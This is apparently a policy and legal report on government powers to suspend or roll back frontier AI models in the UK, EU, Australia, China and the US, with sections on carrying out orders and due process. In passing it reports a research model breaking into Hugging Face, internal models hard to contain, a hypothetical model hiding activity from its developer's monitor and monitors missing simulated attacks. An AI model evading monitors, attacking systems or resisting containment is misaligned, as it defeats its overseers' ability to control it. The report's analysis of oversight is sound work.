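The Act would therefore probably support an order to a British data centre to stop running a model. But governments did not use it even during the Covid pandemic, and ministers cannot make regulations under it until an emergency is at least imminent, so they cannot use it to make a data centre install a shutdown mechanism or practise using one in advance.

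### The kill-switch amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to fill that gap in 2026 by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government introduced the bill in November 2025 to put certain data centres under mandatory security rules for the first time, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. Sobel drafted his amendment with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, and eleven other MPs from several parties supported it.

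Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). No such physical switch exists, but ministers may have the legal authority to order a shutdown, given their broad powers under the 2004 Act.

The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers write regulations giving a secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system it runs. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that a network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services,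 significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Sobel said that the power would also cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. The text does not support this well, because it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, and a model still in training is available to neither. For the same reason, the power would not have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face, even if OpenAI had been running it in Britain.

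Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a revised version in the House of Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. As printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), it would cover emergencies caused by any AI system operating from a data centre. That would include an internal research model, but the minister could stop one only by closing the whole data centre, because the power over individual AI systems would still apply only to widely used ones.

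Both versions would require data centres to install shutdown equipment, set up secure channels for receiving the order and hold regular emergency exercises. The Lords version would put the same duties on AI providers and punish failures with up to two years in prison. After a shutdown, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it could reopen. The American bill has no comparable conditions for restarting.

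The text of the MPs' proposal requires written notice only of action already taken, "as soon as reasonably practicable", although Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the government would have to give operators as much warning as possible. The operator could then ask the High Court to confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or to order compensation.

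Even that right applies only to a separate enforcement power, which lets officials close premises or turn off systems when they suspect an operator of breaking the rules. A data centre operator that simply received a shutdown order would have to challenge it through ordinary judicial review. In the Lords version, the drafters renumbered the paragraphs without updating the cross-references, so the provision on the right to notice refers to the paragraph on prison sentences. These mistakes are easy to fix, but if they remain, they could cause problems for an operator challenging a shutdown in court.

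The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. But neither version sets an expiry date for the order or makes it depend on Parliament's approval, whereas the 2004 Act does both. A permanent AI power would have had weaker limits on duration than the general emergency law it supplemented.

MPs debated the bill on 16 June without voting on Sobel's amendment. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports three votes that day. Two were on clauses about dependence on foreign technology. The third was on an exemption from disclosure, according to Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026).

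### Why the British government said no

The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch on 11 September. A spokesperson said "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable and thought one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure.

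The amendment's supporters had already answered this argument by saying they wanted control over what happens in Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the country "is not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot stop a threat on its own soil. Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, and argued that ministers lacked clear authority to order an emergency shutdown.

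The government's reason is strong for attacks by AI systems running abroad, but it does not explain why ministers should lack a tested way to stop an attack from a data centre in Britain. A national ban can be useful even if it has no force elsewhere. The countries that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX could not stop anyone from flying it in other countries, yet their bans were widely seen as worthwhile. The comparison is limited because an aircraft grounded in Britain cannot crash there, whereas a model running in Virginia can still attack a British hospital over the internet.

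In August, ministers also proposed letting the government order providers of essential services to stop using, disable or modify a supplier's goods or services if it considers them a risk to national security. The supplier could be a foreign company providing the service from abroad. So if ministers thought an American model posed such a risk, they could make British hospitals and power companies stop using it without giving its developer any order.

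The government would have to consider such an order necessary and proportionate, and consult both the customer and the supplier where practicable. But it could skip the consultation on national security grounds, withhold its reasons, and require the recipient to keep the order secret. Ministers would first have to make regulations listing who can receive orders. These would normally need approval from both Houses of Parliament, though an urgent procedure would be available. Once the regulations were in place, the government could issue an order quickly. The order would protect essential services from a model they use themselves, but not from one that somebody else uses to attack them.

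The government proposed a further amendment on 19 October to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Two accounts disagree about how broad the new power is, though neither describes a power to switch a model off. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that it gives ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and to penalise those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that the AI clause in the bill is too narrow. He describes it as a power to gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and notes that near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all.

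The government may still seek such a power. A week before the rejection, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power and no timetable.

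### Withdrawal under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets officials take AI off the market. It treats AI much like other regulated products and distinguishes AI systems from the general-purpose models they are built on. Recalls under the Act include taking a system out of service or disabling its use, so they can apply to hosted software.

Article 79 deals with AI systems that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. The process has several steps:

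1. A national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale in its country, evaluates a system that it has good reason to think presents a risk.
2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days, and the authority can set a shorter deadline.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, or withdraw or recall it.
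4. The European Commission and the other member states then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the other countries must restrict the system too.

If a high-risk system complies with every rule but is still dangerous, Article 82 lets the authority order the company to remove the danger.

For general-purpose models, the Commission acts instead, through its AI Office. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

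The Commission would usually start by asking for documents. If these were not enough, it could evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. Article 93 expressly requires an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm across the EU). The article doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawing a model. A literal reading would therefore let the Commission demand the harsher measure on less evidence, but a court would probably not accept that.

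Companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before a decision, except in urgent cases. They can then challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts, or a national authority's decision in that country's courts. A challenge in the EU's courts does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision.

Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Until then, authorities have fewer rules to enforce for such systems. The postponement does not cover general-purpose models, so the Commission's power over those is unaffected. The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI apps that create fake nude images of people or child sexual abuse material.

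These procedures are much slower than the one that took Fable 5 offline in a day. The urgency exception helps, and a 2019 law on product safety checks, which also covers AI systems, requires authorities to withdraw products that pose a serious risk when nothing else would work. But the authority still has to assess the risk first. The EU may at least learn of incidents quickly. Its voluntary code for developers requires them to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The American bill allows 15 days.

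European officials have used data protection law to act at emergency speed. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there within about a day. It restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy notices and new controls for users. OpenAI could comply by blocking one country because the order depended on where users were, but Anthropic could not do the same in June because its order depended on users' nationality. Relying on another field's law also has limits, because the Italian authority could object to how ChatGPT handled data but not to a model's skill at hacking.

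### Australia's last-resort powers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives officials stronger emergency powers than the EU's AI Act, although it doesn't mention frontier AI. Parliament added these powers in 2021 for serious cyberattacks and extended them in 2024 to other serious incidents. They protect assets such as power grids, hospitals and some data storage and processing services.

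Australia's home affairs minister can authorise the department's secretary to use three kinds of power when an incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent and affects a critical asset, or is likely to. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to the country's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and no existing regulatory system that offers a practical and effective response.

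The mildest power is an order to hand over information. An action direction requires a company to do or stop doing something, which could mean disconnecting a server that runs a dangerous model. For this, the minister must be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and that the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.

If a direction would not work, the government can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, to intervene in the company's systems. This power resembles a limited seizure more than a stop order, because the directorate's staff could change software or disconnect machines themselves. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree first.

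The minister can give an authorisation orally. Before authorising a direction or an intervention, the minister must consult the company unless the delay would defeat the purpose. Each authorisation lasts at most 20 days, although the minister can issue another. Parliament exempted these decisions from the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal officials' decisions, but a company can still ask a court to decide whether the minister exceeded their legal powers. The government must report to a parliamentary committee on intelligence and security.

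The "unwilling or unable" test is the part of Australia's law most worth copying into an AI law. Like California's proposal, it would have left little reason for an order against OpenAI in July. Anthropic was plainly unwilling in June, so that dispute would have been about whether Fable 5 threatened a critical asset. An American official would have had to explain which asset was at risk and how.

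A law built around infrastructure also leaves a gap when the AI system is outside that infrastructure. If a model in California attacked an Australian power company, the minister could make the company disconnect its systems but could not easily act against the model.

### China's duties on providers and emergency planning

China applies most of its controls before a model is released. Under rules issued in 2023, a company offering a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with regulators. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop generating and distributing that content, fix the model and report what happened. Officials can order a company to suspend its service if a breach is serious or the company refuses to correct it. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can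 have Chinese companies block it.

In February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a subject for monitoring and prevention. A national standards committee issued a guide for generative AI providers in September 2025. It defines ten types of incident and four levels of severity, and covers preparation, early warning, response and recovery. The guide is advisory and does not create a shutdown power.

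Zhang and colleagues argue that China has rules for assessing models and reporting incidents but has not yet prepared comparably for an AI catastrophe. Most existing requirements concern content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make developers test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to what they will do if a model has them. Those commitments could include suspending public and internal access.

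China's government can nevertheless act quickly to restrict the people who use AI. In early 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national cyber emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Nobody could have withdrawn the published software, but officials could tell the organisations they control not to run it. Britain's proposed supplier orders would work similarly.

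China's broader network powers also let officials temporarily restrict communications in a region to deal with a major security incident. They need approval from the State Council, the country's cabinet. Such a restriction would cut off much more than a single AI service, as India's shutdown in Kashmir did.

### How the four systems compare

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
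| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Potentially hours | Both Houses must approve within seven days of receiving the regulations; courts can quash them; lapse after 30 days |
| UK: rejected amendment | AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of state | Immediate, once regulations and equipment are in place | Report to Parliament within seven days; express High Court route only for enforcement action |
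| EU: Article 79 | Risk to health, safety or rights | National authority | Usually weeks | Objections from the Commission and member states; national courts |
| EU: Article 93 | Breach of the Act or a systemic risk | European Commission | Usually weeks or more | EU courts |
| Australia: critical infrastructure law | Serious incident affecting a critical asset | Home affairs minister; two more ministers for an intervention | Potentially hours | Limited court review; parliamentary committee; 20 days per authorisation |
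| China: 2023 rules and network powers | Breach of the rules or a major security incident | Regulators; State Council for regional network limits | No fixed timetable, but fast in practice | Administrative appeal or lawsuit, with little judicial independence |

Ministers can act faster than regulators, and Britain and Australia show that a fast order need not be open-ended. Both countries let a minister act first but require the government to justify the action again within weeks. Britain's regulations also lapse unless Parliament approves them. The American bill would allow action about as quickly, but it has neither limit.

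Under the EU's procedure, officials would have to identify the risk or the broken rule, and usually hear the developer's response, before withdrawing a model. These safeguards would suit a fault that emerges over months. If an attack were already under way, European governments would probably have to rely on national emergency laws or on the developer agreeing to act.

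## What it takes to carry out a shutdown or rollback order

Officials depend on the developer's engineers and the cloud companies that host the model to carry out an order, whichever law it rests on. In June this took less than five hours for Fable 5, but many models would be harder to stop. Fable 5 was three days old, ran only in data centres, and had an older model ready to take its place.

### From the order to the confirmation

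Someone at the developer must first receive the order, check that it is genuine and have the authority to act on it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for restricting models after release, suggests giving this job to a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock. The team would follow a plan written in advance and take serious cases to the company's chief information security officer.

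After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The same team could handle a government order, but it would check what the order covered instead of judging the danger.

The developer next stops its own services from passing requests to the model. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that in June, new sessions in Anthropic's apps ran on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, while existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. Customers' own software also got errors until the customers switched it to another model. Cutting off requests is quick, but it could interrupt an agent halfway through changing a database and leave the database in a bad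 state. An order may therefore need an exception for tasks already in progress, like the FAA's for aircraft already in the air.

Cloud hosts have to act too. Amazon told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a host can also suspend a customer's account, limit the customer's supply of chips or refuse to run a model. An official who did not trust a developer could go directly to the host, if the law covered hosts.

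Cutting access to a model may not end everything it has started. Agents often hold passwords and keys to other systems, and a program that an agent launched can keep running without it. Axios reports that the software company MuleSoft sells a tool that blocks the credentials an agent needs. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the central difficulty with AI agents is that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, because many different actors control parts of the system.

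The developer also has to preserve evidence, which under the AI Kill Switch Act would include the weights and operating records. Routine deletion can erase customer data. Anthropic required 30-day retention for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If Anthropic deletes data after 30 days, it would have started erasing launch-day records around 9 July. The suspension ended before then, but a longer one would require an instruction to stop deleting data.

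Finally, the developer confirms that it has complied, and an official checks. The official can easily do part of the check from outside by sending the model requests and seeing whether it responds, but the check has to cover every route to the model. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* found that when the model returned, it responded through one of Amazon's interfaces, while another reported in all five regions tried that the model did not exist. An inspector who tested only the second interface would have wrongly concluded that the model was off.

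Outside tests cannot show whether the developer's staff are still using the model. To check that, an inspector needs records of what the company's chips are running, or a visit to the data centre. Rollbacks are harder to verify than suspensions because a version of the model stays in service, and the inspector has to establish which one. One way is to compare a digital fingerprint of the weights file in use with that of the approved version.

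Existing law gives little guidance on these steps. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could restart.

### Matching the measure to the danger

Developers have milder options than a full shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues call the whole range "deployment corrections", a term that also appears in the AI Kill Switch Act. The table groups these corrections into five steps.

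| Measure | What the developer does | Danger it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit use | Caps requests per hour or computing power | Misuse that depends on volume, such as mass disinformation | One dangerous answer can still get through |
| Block accounts | Cuts off suspects, or everyone except approved users | Misuse by outsiders it can identify | Attackers can open or steal other accounts |
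| Disable one capability | Filters some answers, or removes a tool such as web browsing | A known jailbreak, or an agent doing harm through one tool | Filters also block harmless work |
| Return to an earlier version | Puts an older model back into service | A fault that arrived with an update | The older model may share the fault or break customers' software |
| Full stop | Stops the model inside and outside the company | A model acting against instructions, or a danger nobody understands yet | Everyone who relies on the model loses it |

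Blocking accounts helps only when the danger comes from users. A model may act against instructions while working for a customer who has done nothing wrong, in which case the developer has to take away the model's tools or stop running it.

O'Brien and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases of misuse. In the first, political opponents use AI agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer caps the number of prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and keeps the cap for several months while it identifies the culprits. In the second, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the developer can repair them and obtain instructions for making a biological weapon. The developer withdraws the model from everyone, including approved customers, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

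Narrow measures often take longer to prepare than blunt ones. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a filter aimed at one jailbreak, and the model came back with it in July. If the filter had existed on 12 June, officials could have asked for that instead. When a danger is new, a graduated response may sensibly start with a full stop and relax as the developer builds narrower controls.

### When a hospital loses its model

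Suppose a hospital's software uses a frontier model to draft discharge summaries for doctors to sign, and to check new prescriptions against patients' records and send warnings to the pharmacy's computer. On a Friday evening, the government orders the developer to go back to the previous version. The developer shuts off the newer model, and the software company switches the hospital to the older one.

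The rollback works well for the summaries. Staff don't have to spend the weekend typing them, and although the older model may write them less well, a doctor reads each one before signing it and has a good chance of catching mistakes.

The prescription checks are riskier. *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night* (Kondratiuk, 2026) describes running a critical workflow on a backup model the day after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. According to a reader's comment on the article, the prompts needed restructuring, the backup formatted its calls to other software differently, and some steps silently did nothing. The reader thought the silent failures were the worst part, because an outage is at least obvious.

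Suppose the hospital's newer model normally sends 100 warnings a day, and the older one sends five of those in a format that the pharmacy's computer ignores. The pharmacists see 95 warnings and no error message, so they have no reason to look for the other five. If the checking had stopped altogether, they would know to check every prescription by hand. The hospital should probably use the older model for summaries and go back to checking prescriptions by hand until someone has tested the replacement.

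Officials could also let the hospital keep the newer model. That would make sense if outsiders were misusing it and the hospital's account was secure. It would be a bad idea if the model had started acting against instructions, since a hospital is one of the worst places for that to happen.

Organisations can prepare by listing which processes depend on which models and planning a fallback for the most important ones, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are the most exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few frontier models. Forrester's *Total Recall* also warns against relying on one model, but argues that moving to a foreign supplier only replaces one government's controls with another's.

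The June suspension is a poor guide to how much damage a withdrawal can do. Forrester thinks large companies probably suffered little because Anthropic withdrew the models so soon after launch. In earlier cases, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its language model Galactica after three days, O'Brien and colleagues note. None of these models had been in use long enough to show what would happen if a government suspended one that hospitals had relied on for a year.

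### How far an order reaches

A hosted public model is the easiest kind to stop. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down a system confined to data centres is fairly straightforward, but it becomes much harder once the system has spread to personal computers.

A shutdown or rollback order is harder to apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. Anthropic disclosed such a model in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. To stop a model like this, an order would have to cover employees' access, automated research and any further training. It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order that broad. Officials would also struggle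 to verify compliance, because they could not test the model from outside.

This gap may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told Axios in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

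The article relies on anonymous sources and gives no test results that outsiders could check. But the Hugging Face attack showed that the danger from internal models is real. If developers do keep their strongest models to themselves, a law that only lets officials cut off customers will not cover the models that most worry the developers' own staff.

An order can make cloud companies stop running an open-weight model, but it cannot stop people running copies on their own machines, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan. One proposed remedy is to control the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would work only with valid authorisation, according to Axios. This would not affect ordinary chips already in use. It would also require cooperation between countries, and withholding authorisation would stop everything on the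 chip, including harmless work.

A government may still be able to shut down a model hosted abroad if the developer is based at home. AWS (2026) offered Fable 5 from data centres in Stockholm as well as Virginia, and the June order ended service from both because Anthropic and Amazon are American. If the developer and the host were both Chinese, American officials could act only against networks and users at home, or ask Beijing for help. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines that already advise AI providers to monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time, but a provider would answer to Chinese regulators about what it found. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if a country issues orders to cloud companies, their customers may move to hosts in less regulated countries.

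### Objections to a required switch

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act say that a required switch would give attackers a target. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip put private messages at risk, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. It adds that foreign governments may not want AI agents that an American company can turn off remotely.

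Supporters reply that customers would gain from controls they can verify. Guccione told ITPro that a switch would not make AI secure by itself but would set a minimum standard for emergencies, so customers would no longer have to take each vendor's word. For hosted models, a simpler answer is that developers can already turn them off, as Anthropic did in June. The bill would add some risk if it led to a standard channel for orders that an impostor could use, but a developer could reduce it by calling the department back and requiring two employees to approve a shutdown. The objection is much stronger for models that customers run on their own machines, because the developer might have to add remote access that does not exist today.

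Suddenly withdrawing an AI system can also cause harm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt customers' work overnight, especially if officials acted too aggressively or without clear standards. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries people could die. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu answers that the bill's graduated framework would match the government's tools to the severity of the incident. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* suggests regular drills, such as a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months. A drill that short would show which systems fail immediately, but not what happens after a week on a fallback. Hospitals would need warning, and it would be safer to start with one model than with all of them.

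The last objection is that an order may come too late. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that officials would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. DW also reports a concern that future models may be able to bypass a kill switch. Supporters such as ControlAI answer that preparation saves time, because without agreed procedures, someone who spots a problem in another company's model could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

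Better monitoring could save time too. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, according to Axios, but it made that judgement in hindsight about a known attack. Anthropic's results are less encouraging, since across ten trials its monitors never caught 20 of 40 simulated attacks and caught only eight every time.

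In Perez's study, two language models classified about 1,400 reported AI incidents and found no sign that anyone had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that Perez kept. People mostly lacked the technical ability to stop AI agents and systems causing physical harm, and mostly lacked the legal authority to stop systems causing informational or economic harm. The data probably undercount successful stops, because an incident halted early may never enter a database. Perez recommends requiring the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it, along with backup systems that do not depend on AI in case the stop fails.

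## Hearings, secret evidence, free speech and court review

A developer that obeys a shutdown order within hours has to challenge it afterwards. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without "due process of law", which ordinarily requires some kind of hearing first. For more than a century, though, the Supreme Court has let officials act first in an emergency and hold the hearing later. A developer's challenge will therefore usually be about how soon the hearing must come and what evidence the company may see. If the order also restricts speech, the government has more to justify.

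### How much of a hearing the Constitution requires

Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out the test that courts usually apply. Justice Lewis Powell was writing for the Supreme Court about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped after a state agency decided he had recovered. Eldridge wanted a full hearing before the payments ended. To decide how much process the government owes someone, a court weighs three things:

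- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, partly because he would receive the missed payments if he won later, and because the decision depended mostly on doctors' written reports rather than on witnesses' honesty. The Supreme Court also noted that the agency gave people its reasons and a summary of the evidence before stopping their payments, let their representatives see the whole file, and accepted a reply. Appeals took more than a year, which counted in Eldridge's favour but not enough to change the result.

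The developer of a suspended model may lack both of the main protections Eldridge had. It would not automatically recover its lost revenue if it won in court, and officials may not have shown it their file. But holding a hearing before a suspension leaves a possibly dangerous model running, while paying Eldridge for longer risked only the government's money.

### Acting first and hearing the owner later

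In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone bad. The company refused, so the inspectors stopped its entire business. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued before the Supreme Court that there was no need to hurry, because the poultry would keep for three months in the freezer.

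The Court replied that someone would have to guard the barrels in the meantime, and that a legislature could reasonably decide to have rotten food destroyed at once. The owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to prove to a jury that the poultry was unfit to eat. Their finding at the warehouse would not bind the owner.

The justices were more critical of the decision to close the whole warehouse, which seemed to them "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company's lawyer did not press the point, so the ruling did not depend on it. Suspending one faulty AI model is like condemning the barrels, while taking down everything a developer sells until it cooperates would be like closing the warehouse.

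The Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* concerned a power much closer to an AI stop order. A federal law required the secretary of the interior to halt a surface coal mine immediately if an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened imminent environmental harm. Congress had in mind the 1972 collapse of a mine-waste dam at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, which killed 124 people.

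A district judge blocked the power because the standards seemed too subjective. Inspectors had issued three orders against one company, which lost a significant amount of money before officials overturned the orders on appeal. The judge also thought five days was too long for a company to wait for a first answer and required one within 24 hours.

The Supreme Court rejected both conclusions. It found the law specific enough, partly because the law defined a danger of death or serious injury by whether a rational person would stay exposed to it until someone fixed the problem. The Court thought the three overturned orders showed that the review process worked. It said three mistakes fell far short of a pattern of abuse, which might have changed the result.

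The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) settled what evidence officials must show the company, which neither of the two rulings above did. The case matters here because the AI Kill Switch Act would send developers' appeals to the same court. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon in 2012. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers, stopped construction on national security grounds. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell.

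The court held that the government had violated Ralls's right to due process. Under the ruling, as quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2014), a company must at least learn of the official action, see the unclassified evidence behind it and get a chance to rebut that evidence. Ralls had met the committee and given it information, but the court called this "plainly not enough" because Ralls could not respond to concerns that nobody had explained (Squire Patton Boggs, *Ralls v. CFIUS*, 2014). The government did not have to disclose classified evidence, however (Jones Day, *D.C. Circuit Holds That CFIUS Must Provide Due Process*, 2014).

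The statute in *Ralls* expressly barred courts from reviewing the president's findings, but the court still heard the constitutional claim. A developer could presumably also bring a due process claim against an export-control order, even though export controls are exempt from most ordinary review.

### The June order

The government could defend its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an ordinary use of emergency power. Before issuing the order, officials asked Anthropic to act, which gave the company more warning than mine operators were entitled to in *Hodel*. The controls lasted 18 days, less than the 30 days a mine could stay closed without a public hearing. Anthropic also kept selling its other models.

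*Ralls* makes it harder for the government to argue that nobody has a property right to serve foreign customers, because Ralls had substantial property interests in the wind farms even though the government could review its purchase. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider due process a negligible obstacle to rules requiring approval before a model's release, though they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Anthropic had already released its models and had contracts with customers, so its claim was stronger than that of a company waiting for approval.

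Anthropic's best argument would concern the risk of error. Rozenshtein described the order as a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". By the time he wrote, three days after the order, Anthropic was already saying that other public models could find the same software flaws. Officials could have learned of that objection quickly, and with little burden on the government, by sharing their evidence and asking for a response.

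The later talks may have fixed the problem, depending on what officials disclosed in them. Anthropic obtained Amazon's report, but the Commerce Department has not published its own evaluation of the risks. A claim based on *Ralls* would be weak if officials explained that evaluation to Anthropic's staff, but if they listened to Anthropic without telling it what they had found, they made the same mistake as CFIUS.

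A court would probably have upheld the order for its first few days, when the facts were unclear. The government's legal position weakened with each week that it kept the models offline without stating in writing the conditions for restoring them.

### The House bill's appeal terms

The bill resembles the mining law in *Hodel* in some ways, but its review procedure is much thinner.

| | Mining law in *Hodel* | AI Kill Switch Act |
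|---|---|---|
| What officials must find | A violation causing immediate danger to the public or threatening imminent environmental harm | A covered incident has occurred |
| What must come first | A federal inspection | Consultation with two other senior officials |
| First request for relief | At any time, with an answer due in five days | Within 48 hours, with an answer due in five days |
| Later review | An administrative hearing, then a court | The D.C. Circuit, if the company petitions within 60 days |
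| When the order expires | After 30 days, unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine | No set date |

Supporters can point out that the Supreme Court has upheld vaguer triggers than the bill's. In *Hodel* it cited an earlier case that allowed immediate action in an air-safety "emergency", with little further definition. The bill describes four kinds of incident, allows only a proportionate response and sets the same five-day deadline the Court accepted for mines. It also lets developers go directly to a federal appeals court.

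The weakest part of the bill is that a covered incident need not be an emergency. Suppose a model hid something from its developer's monitor last month and the developer has since fixed the fault. The secretary could still find that a covered incident "has occurred", even though nobody is in danger now. The requirement that action be proportionate to the incident's "immediacy" should rule out a shutdown, but the developer would have to persuade the secretary or a court of this while its model was offline.

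The bill also doesn't require the secretary to show the company any evidence. But the agency could subpoena the company's documents and testimony, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation. The D.C. Circuit would probably order the disclosure that *Ralls* requires, but a developer might spend weeks getting that ruling.

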